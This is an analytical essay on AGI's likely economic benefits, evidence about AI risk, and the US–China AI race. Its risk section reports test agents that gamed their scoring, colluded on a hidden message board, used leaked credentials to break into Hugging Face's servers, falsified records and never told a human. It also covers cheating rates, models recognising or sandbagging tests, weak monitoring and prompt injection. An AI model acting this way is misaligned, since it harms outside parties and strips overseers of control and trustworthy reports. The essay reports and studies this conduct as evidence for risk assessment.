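Productivity growth has picked up a little. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. That is faster than the average of 1.6% a year since 2007, but slower than the average of 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025).

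Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible for the pickup in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes it mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and notes that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic and thinks the economy is starting to benefit from several years of preparation, according to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026).

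His argument rests on what economists call the productivity J-curve. A company that takes five of its 100 employees off their normal work to redesign its processes around AI will produce less for a while, and official statistics do not count the new processes as output. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Fed, makes the same point about the transition to AI. The J-curve reasonably explains why gains might arrive late, but on its own it is weak evidence that they will arrive at all, since a disappointing technology would also start with a dip.

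### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known forecast of small gains is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI would take over by the amount it would save. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years. That comes to 4.6% of all work. If AI cut the cost of that work by 14.4%, productivity would rise by

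0.046 · 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

Such a small effect would be invisible in the yearly figures. It also means that Acemoglu's forecast could be far too low even if Furman is right that the signs are small. Productivity growth is now half a percentage point above its recent average, and if AI caused just an eighth of that difference, it would already be adding about as much each year as Acemoglu expected. (His figure is for productivity per unit of labour and capital together, so the comparison is approximate.)

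Acemoglu took his estimate of the savings from experiments with the AI tools of the time, and did not claim to forecast the effects of AGI. With his method, the gain would be 25% instead of 0.66% if AI took over half of all work and halved its cost. The dispute is therefore about the inputs, and one of them, the share of work that AI can do, has risen much faster than he assumed.

### Jobs and pay

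Workers' share of income has fallen. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share began to decline long before generative AI, though a fall is also what one would expect if AI moved income from workers to owners. Pay can rise even as labour's share falls. If total income grows by 4% while labour's share slips from 50% to 49.6%, workers receive about 3.2% more.

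The evidence on entry-level jobs is more worrying. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such drop. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic may explain part of the fall, but the study still found a relative decline when it compared workers within the same company.

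Few companies have dismissed people because of AI. Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies that use its products, and Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs* reports that only two of the companies had cut a job because AI could do all of it. About two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they would have without AI. At Anthropic itself, an extreme case, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, according to Inc. Russia.

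Carollo and colleagues find only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole, perhaps because layoff figures don't include people who were never hired. It is also hard to tell how much hiring there would have been without AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the United States had created almost no jobs over the previous year, but that its labour force had hardly grown either. Furman told Krugman in *bubbel trubbel* (2026) that he fears the next recession, because companies that lay people off may find they don't need to hire them back.

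### Learning

Andreessen's promise of a patient tutor for every child is one of the few that researchers have already tested with randomised trials. Three trials reported in 2026 had quite different results.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* describes eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led their classes in using Google's Gemini tutor. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year and enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained most. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* found only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the Khan Academy website with an AI tutor, about the same as the website produces without one. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American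 university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The most likely reason for the differences is how the students used the tutors. In Sierra Leone, a teacher made sure that every student used the tutor to learn. In Tennessee, students rarely opened theirs. The university students may have let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves, although we can't tell this from a fall in grades alone. Teachers were probably also scarcer in Sierra Leone, so a tutor added more to what students already had.

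A cleverer tutor would not necessarily have helped in Tennessee, where the problem was that pupils didn't use the one they had. A tutor that was better at answering questions might have made things worse at the university.

### Would AGI meet the same bottlenecks?

Many economists argue from such evidence that AGI's benefits would be much smaller than its abilities suggest. New drugs have to be tested, power stations have to be built, and both need approval. These steps would take time however much thinking AGI could do, so they would come to limit overall progress.

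The arithmetic is the same as for a single research project held up by slow experiments. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Doing 10% of the work instantly makes the job 11% faster, and doing 90% makes it ten times as fast, so most of the speedup comes when AI can do nearly all of the work.

This makes today's small gains weak evidence about AGI. People who expect AGI to speed up progress tenfold and people who expect it to do so twofold should both predict that AI which does a tenth of the work will have a barely noticeable effect. They disagree about how much of the work AGI could never speed up. If that share is 10%, progress could reach at most ten times today's pace, the rate Amodei's compressed century requires, but if it is 40%, the limit is two and a half times.

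Optimists reply that AGI would work on the bottlenecks too. This is convincing where the bottleneck is human thought. Anthropic's study of its own staff, as Inc. Russia describes it, found that the AI spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to answer. Making the AI infinitely fast would speed those sessions up by only a quarter, but an AI that could also take the person's decisions would make them five times as fast. Similarly, software took a day to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so long that human referees would have needed years.

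AI research may be another field with few physical limits, because its experiments run on computers. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks from the published version. If METR is right, AI could become far more capable long before it does much for medicine.

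The optimists' reply is less convincing about trials and construction. AGI might find a blood test that predicts after a month whether a patient will survive five years, but unless existing records were good enough, researchers would have to follow patients for five years to confirm it. Robots could build laboratories faster, but someone would have to build the robots first. AGI can help most by raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials. If one in ten now succeeds and AGI raised that to two in ten, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as it does now.

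Institutions differ from the other bottlenecks because people can choose to change them. The nine-month approval of the COVID-19 vaccines shows how fast regulators can move. But some delays exist to protect people, and Amodei's proposed speed limit would add another. To clear bottlenecks by itself, AGI would have to run trials, direct factories and make decisions that people now make. Getting the benefits faster therefore depends on giving AI the kind of autonomy that people who fear losing control of it most want to withhold.

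### General or narrow systems

The achievements in mathematics came from general models. OpenAI's results came from one model, mostly with a single prompt per problem, and Claude is the kind of system people also use to write emails. These results count against the idea that separate tools for each task could provide all the benefits of AGI.

In medicine, narrow systems such as AlphaFold and Insilico's drug-design software have done more than general ones. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models to make predictions in a particular field. The scientists surveyed used specialised models about as much as they used coding assistants.

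This record supports Aguirre's proposal for narrow AI better in medicine, where the promises are greatest, than in mathematics. It doesn't show that narrow tools would be enough, because people, and increasingly general models, still decide what to test and interpret the results. But today's general models are not yet AGI, so people can have some of the benefits of generality without building anything more capable.

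### Measurements that would move each side

Phase 2 trials would be the most informative. If the true success rate of AI-designed drugs were 60%, about 50 further results would probably be enough to distinguish it from the usual 40%. That should convince a sceptic that AI is getting better at biology and not only at chemistry. If the rate stayed at 40% even for drugs designed by much stronger models, Amodei's argument about trials would be much weaker.

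The main economic test is whether productivity keeps pace with AI's abilities. Productivity growth above 3% a year for several years, continuing after the construction boom ended, would be hard to reconcile with forecasts like Acemoglu's. If AI could do nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index but productivity still grew by only 2% a year, optimists would have to explain why such cheap labour had so little economic effect.

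The scientists' backlog of untested hypotheses would give an earlier sign. It should start to shrink if AI and robots are speeding up experiments, and keep growing if they are only adding ideas. For jobs, the test is whether companies rehire young workers in occupations exposed to AI after the next recession. For learning, researchers could repeat the Tennessee trial with teachers leading the lessons, as in Sierra Leone, to see whether the disappointing result came from the tutor or from how the schools used it.

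## What incidents, safety reviews and expert surveys say about the danger

Any calculation about whether to launch, delay or race for AGI needs a probability of disaster, which nobody can measure for a system that does not exist yet. Researchers can study how today's AI misbehaves, check how well companies control it, and ask experts for estimates. Since July 2026, the evidence about misbehaviour has become much more detailed and more worrying, but the experts' estimates are still little more than informed guesses.

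### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

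OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved within the rules. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them found a place where it could leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the permitted flaw. They spent the following days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI ran no such check.

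The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Some agents were looking for data stored there that might show how the scorer worked. One found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July the agents got into the company's servers. About 700 took part, including more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts.

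The agents also organised themselves. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ended their own tests early, giving up any chance of passing, to gather information for the rest.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But agents considered alerting a person in only three to six transcripts, and none did so. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot.

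Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### A warning of catastrophe or a failure of engineering

There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI's engineering was at fault. The company gave agents impossible tasks, let some of them work for days, and connected them all to a shared software store that let them reach one another. It had also had a warning in late June, when agents took control of the same store and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI paused some tests, wiped the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. Solvable tasks and proper isolation would probably have prevented the attack.

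Anthropic at first gave much the same explanation after Claude broke into outsiders' systems, telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

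Others see the Hugging Face attack as a sign of much worse to come. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The agents were only trying to pass a test, yet they gathered credentials, computing resources and allies, and broke into a company that had nothing to do with their task. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of loss of control predicts that an AI persistently pursuing almost any aim will act this way. Hundreds of agents watched the attack and none told a human, which weakens the hope that AIs will report one another's misconduct.

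The two explanations are compatible. Poor engineering gave the agents an opportunity, but it does not explain why nearly all of them took it. A developer can close the gaps it knows about, but more capable agents will find others. The engineering explanation is reassuring about this attack, but much less reassuring about AGI.

The incident is weaker evidence that AI would try to take over. The agents rarely showed intent to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, and nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigation did not cover the crucial question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful if it had helped them pass, or how training had produced the behaviour.

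There was also too much material for the three investigators to read in six days, so they had to rely on AI to analyse most of it. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. It made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have lied without the investigators noticing.

### What outside reviewers concluded

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its models. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

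METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called its evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

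The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's own internal account. Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing. The reviewers' reasoning matters more than their verdict, because a low risk that depends on AI's limited abilities will not stay low as those abilities grow. METR had already found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning AI that runs without the company's permission (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026).

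Those abilities are growing quickly, since the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned the speed-up may be limited to tasks a computer can grade, which would make it less alarming. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR still considered the risk of catastrophe from those models low.

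Safety tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and may behave differently when they do, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. A good result could then mean either that the model is safe or only that it recognised the test.

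### How often models cheat

An AI cheats, or "hacks its reward", when it satisfies the check on a task without doing the task. This behaviour often comes from training, where a model rewarded for passing checks can learn to pass them dishonestly. The British government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its cybersecurity tests, all five leading models it examined tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of runs (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*).

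In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of many more models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often each model cheated across 25 scenarios.

Table 10: Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, December 2026

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
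| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Two of the most capable models are among those that cheat least, so a model can be capable without cheating often. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of misbehaviour a great deal, and some have tried harder or succeeded better than others. This is some of the best evidence for optimists who think that the danger depends on how companies build AI.

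The evidence also supports the argument that it matters who builds AGI first, but the safest developer is hard to identify, because a company could do better than its rivals against one danger and worse against another that turns out to matter more. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads, two Google models did best. Attackers succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for a model from NVIDIA.

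Even the lowest rate is not very low. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such temptations many times a day. If the temptations were independent, an agent that met 100 of them would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once at Astra's rate of 0.8% (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), and more than a 98% chance at Fable's. Most of that cheating would do little harm. But the tests measure a minor, common kind of dishonesty. An AI that seldom cut corners could still do something disastrous when far more was at stake.

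### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one question, they estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

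The gap between the two figures comes from a minority who gave much higher numbers, and it can affect what the survey implies. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only above a risk of about 7%, so a planner who adopted the median would launch at once, whereas one who adopted the mean would wait about eight years. (The comparison is rough, because the question also covered disasters that leave people alive.)

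About 68% of the researchers surveyed thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so roughly a third of all respondents held both views. The views are consistent, since someone can give 70% to good outcomes, 25% to middling or bad ones and 5% to extinction. Anyone deciding whether to build AGI needs to consider both views, even though advocates on either side can quote only the one that supports their case.

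The answers depend heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. This second question covers only some of the disasters in the first, so a consistent person could not give it a higher probability. Wording affected the forecasts of timing even more. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

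The median has also barely moved as AI has improved. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a 2016 survey in which researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. If the researchers had based their estimates on evidence, seven years of rapid progress should have raised or lowered them. Many may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

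Many AI experts are unfamiliar with ideas used to argue that AI is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any aim gives an AI reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Individual estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from almost zero, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

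Professional forecasters have been much less worried than AI experts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, debated the risks with specialists for months. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists, and the debate did little to narrow the gap.

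### Public opinion and consent

The American public is more pessimistic than AI experts about AI in general. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. The 64% support for a conditional ban in the Future of Life Institute's poll is consistent with this pessimism.

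Survey results can depend more on who answers than on what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard University, using a question adapted from the researchers' survey. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical, and the organisers had also changed the question's wording slightly.

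Polls can show that developers lack the public's agreement, which is relevant to the objection that they are imposing a risk without consent. Showing that people do consent is much harder, because informed consent requires knowing roughly how large the risk is, and experts disagree about that. People would also need to consider what they might lose by waiting. Someone who supports a ban "until it is safe" might change their mind if they had cancer and the wait was 30 years, or might support the ban more firmly after reading about the Hugging Face attack.

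Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. Even a large majority of them could not consent for everyone else, or for the Americans who disagreed. But democracies routinely impose smaller risks on minorities, so requiring everyone's consent would forbid most new technology. Polls are better evidence of whether a government has a mandate to regulate AI than of whether the risk is justified.

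### Why estimates of doom have no track record

We can't judge forecasts of human extinction the way we judge a weather forecaster, by checking whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Extinction has never happened, and no one would be left to check the forecasts if it did.

Years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 10%, and we start by trusting them equally. The chance of five years without a disaster is 95% on the first estimate and 59% on the second, so after five such years we should favour the first forecaster by about 62 to 38. But most pessimists predict disaster only after someone builds superintelligence, so the years before that are not evidence against their prediction.

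Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked against later results, and most have been too cautious. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof.

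Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

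These errors matter for estimates of doom because they often include a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who sees a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2100, and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone if built, puts the overall risk at 1%. If superintelligence turns out to be a few years away, that person's estimate should rise to 5%, even though their view of its danger has not changed. The superforecasters' figure may be low partly because they expect AI to develop slowly. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel polled in spring 2026, the median superforecaster still did not expect AI to beat leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2047.

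Todd's results are a good reason to trust company leaders and AI experts more than superforecasters about how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to trust them more about whether it will be safe. Test scores can mostly be predicted by extending a trend, while predicting a catastrophe requires judging what an AI would do with powers that no AI has had. Company leaders also have financial reasons to describe their products as powerful and controllable.

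Safety researchers have made the same kind of mistake. METR's team had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 15% to 30% for the year, far less than METR then estimated. These errors should make people less confident in any forecast that gives developers several more years to prepare.

### What would raise or lower the estimates

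The most alarming new evidence would be an attack like July's by agents that had solvable tasks and were properly isolated, because poor engineering could not explain it. It would also be a bad sign if agents deliberately hid their actions from people, rather than from an automated scorer. Another would be a model that cheated rarely in tests but often in ordinary use, which would suggest that developers had taught it to recognise tests rather than to behave well.

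Some findings could justify more optimism. Researchers could place one misbehaving agent among hundreds of others and count how many reported it. A result of 90% would be a real change from July, when none did. Cheating rates that stayed below 1% in real work through several more generations of models would show that alignment methods were keeping up with capability. If reviewers such as METR judged a model strong enough to cause a catastrophe but still rated the risk as low because they had good evidence about its aims, that would be far more reassuring than their present verdict.

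Good behaviour in tests can lower the estimates by only a limited amount. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000. They would need about three million clean trials to show with the same confidence that it would attempt something catastrophic less than once in a million opportunities, and every trial would have to be realistic enough that the model could not tell it from real work. Researchers would have to assess dangers that rare by finding out why a model behaves as it does, for example by reading its aims from its internal workings.

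## Whether a rival would build AGI if the leader stopped

A high risk of disaster gives a developer a reason to stop only if stopping would lower the risk. Developers who say someone else would build AGI anyway are predicting who would build it, how soon and how carefully. The prediction is nearly true if a single American company stops, because its nearest rivals are only weeks or months behind. It is much less certain if the whole United States stops, because China, the only other country with companies near the frontier, has far less computing power and gets some of its progress from American models and chips.

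### If one company stopped

A developer that stops improving its models soon falls behind its rivals. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third for intelligence on one widely used index. Two months later it ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

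Customers can also switch to a rival quickly. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5, then its best public model. Anthropic could not easily check nationalities, so it closed the model to everyone until July, according to Hindustan Times' *Chips, theft and a shutdown*. The day after the order, the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at less than a tenth of Fable's price. In The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, a Los Angeles entrepreneur said GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work.

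In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Google and Anthropic released new models in the following weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

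This shows that rivals will not wait for a company that withholds a model, and that the company can withhold one without falling far behind. It is weak evidence of what would happen if OpenAI stopped altogether, because Google and Anthropic had probably planned their releases long before, and OpenAI kept working on a successor.

In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks low whatever its competitors did, but this is even weaker evidence. It shows only what Anthropic expected its rivals to do, since they had not yet had to choose. It also made that expectation harder to test, because without the promise Anthropic is less likely to stop and find out whether its rivals would stop too.

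### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index of AI capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind. In October, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan estimated the American lead at about 6 months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

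Headlines have swung much more than these figures. When Kimi K3 beat the best American models at one kind of web programming, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how models did when British and American government testers asked them to attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed an average of 28.5.

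Estimates of how far Chinese models lag depend partly on the tests used. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found them four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suggests that Chinese companies may be tailoring their models to the tests, perhaps unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Estimates also vary by subject. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found two Chinese models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, smaller than the gap of six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

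The smallest estimate of the gap is 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026). It compares ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. On the usual scale, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% gap cannot be converted into months, and people comparing everyday answers may not notice a difference that matters greatly in research.

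The largest figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months, is a forecast. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure this lead by restricting China's access to chips and to the outputs of American models. The paper estimated that the lead in May 2026 was "at least several months".

Analysts also disagree about the trend. CAISI found the gap widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding steady. These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test. Companies in both countries may have better unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

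### Computing power

The difference in computing power is much larger. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI diplomacy, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. He gives no source. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training models as China, according to Heffernan. Miailhe's ratio is lower, at five to one, partly because a country's total capacity also includes chips that serve customers.

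China cannot easily make up the difference with its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The United States has five times as much computing power as China. If China's total doubled every year, it would take about 2.3 years to reach the present American level, yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones. Chinese developers must therefore be getting more from each chip, and some of what helps them comes from the American companies they are trying to catch up with.

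### What followers gain from the leader

Rivals learn from a leader's success what is possible and roughly how to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several companies produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power.

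Followers can also send a leader's model many questions and train their own models on the answers, a method usually called distillation. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation.

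The Institute for Progress estimates that the sixteenfold American advantage in computing power would amount to a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts the lead to about 6.5 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies as much as two doublings would, letting them do the same with a quarter of the computing power. Epoch AI similarly guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold gap by a factor of several but probably not close it.

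Others think this exaggerates the importance of distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's answers give training a good start, but that Chinese progress would not slow much without them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls the effect of the exchanges that Anthropic described "very mixed". A model also needs a lot of practice solving problems by trial and error, which copying answers cannot replace.

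Staff carry knowledge between companies, but this helps leaders as well as followers. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

American companies' effect on their Chinese rivals' funding is the hardest influence to measure. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million (CAISI, 2026). Investors are much more likely to pay over 600 times a company's revenue when they have seen American companies earn billions from similar products. American models also give Chinese companies a target. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has said he wants to match Claude Fable 5 by the first quarter of 2027.

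### How much later AGI would come

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and would build AGI in 24 months. If the Americans all stopped today and the Chinese kept to their present pace, China would build AGI in 33 months, so the delay would be nine months, the same as the American lead.

But the Chinese might not keep to their present pace. For the first nine months they would be covering ground that the Americans had already covered, and could still learn from existing papers and models. After that they would have nobody to copy. If f is their speed from then on, as a multiple of their present speed, AGI would be delayed by

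9 + 24 · (1/f − 1) months.

Table 11: Delay to AGI if a leader nine months ahead stops two years before finishing

| Followers' speed once they draw level (f) | Months until AGI | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 24 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 33 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 41 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 33 |

The delay is therefore at least nine months if the followers don't speed up. They might speed up if the leaders' staff, customers and investors moved to them, or if their government saw a chance to win. But to cancel the delay completely, they would have to progress 60% faster than now, with a shortage of chips and no American company to learn from.

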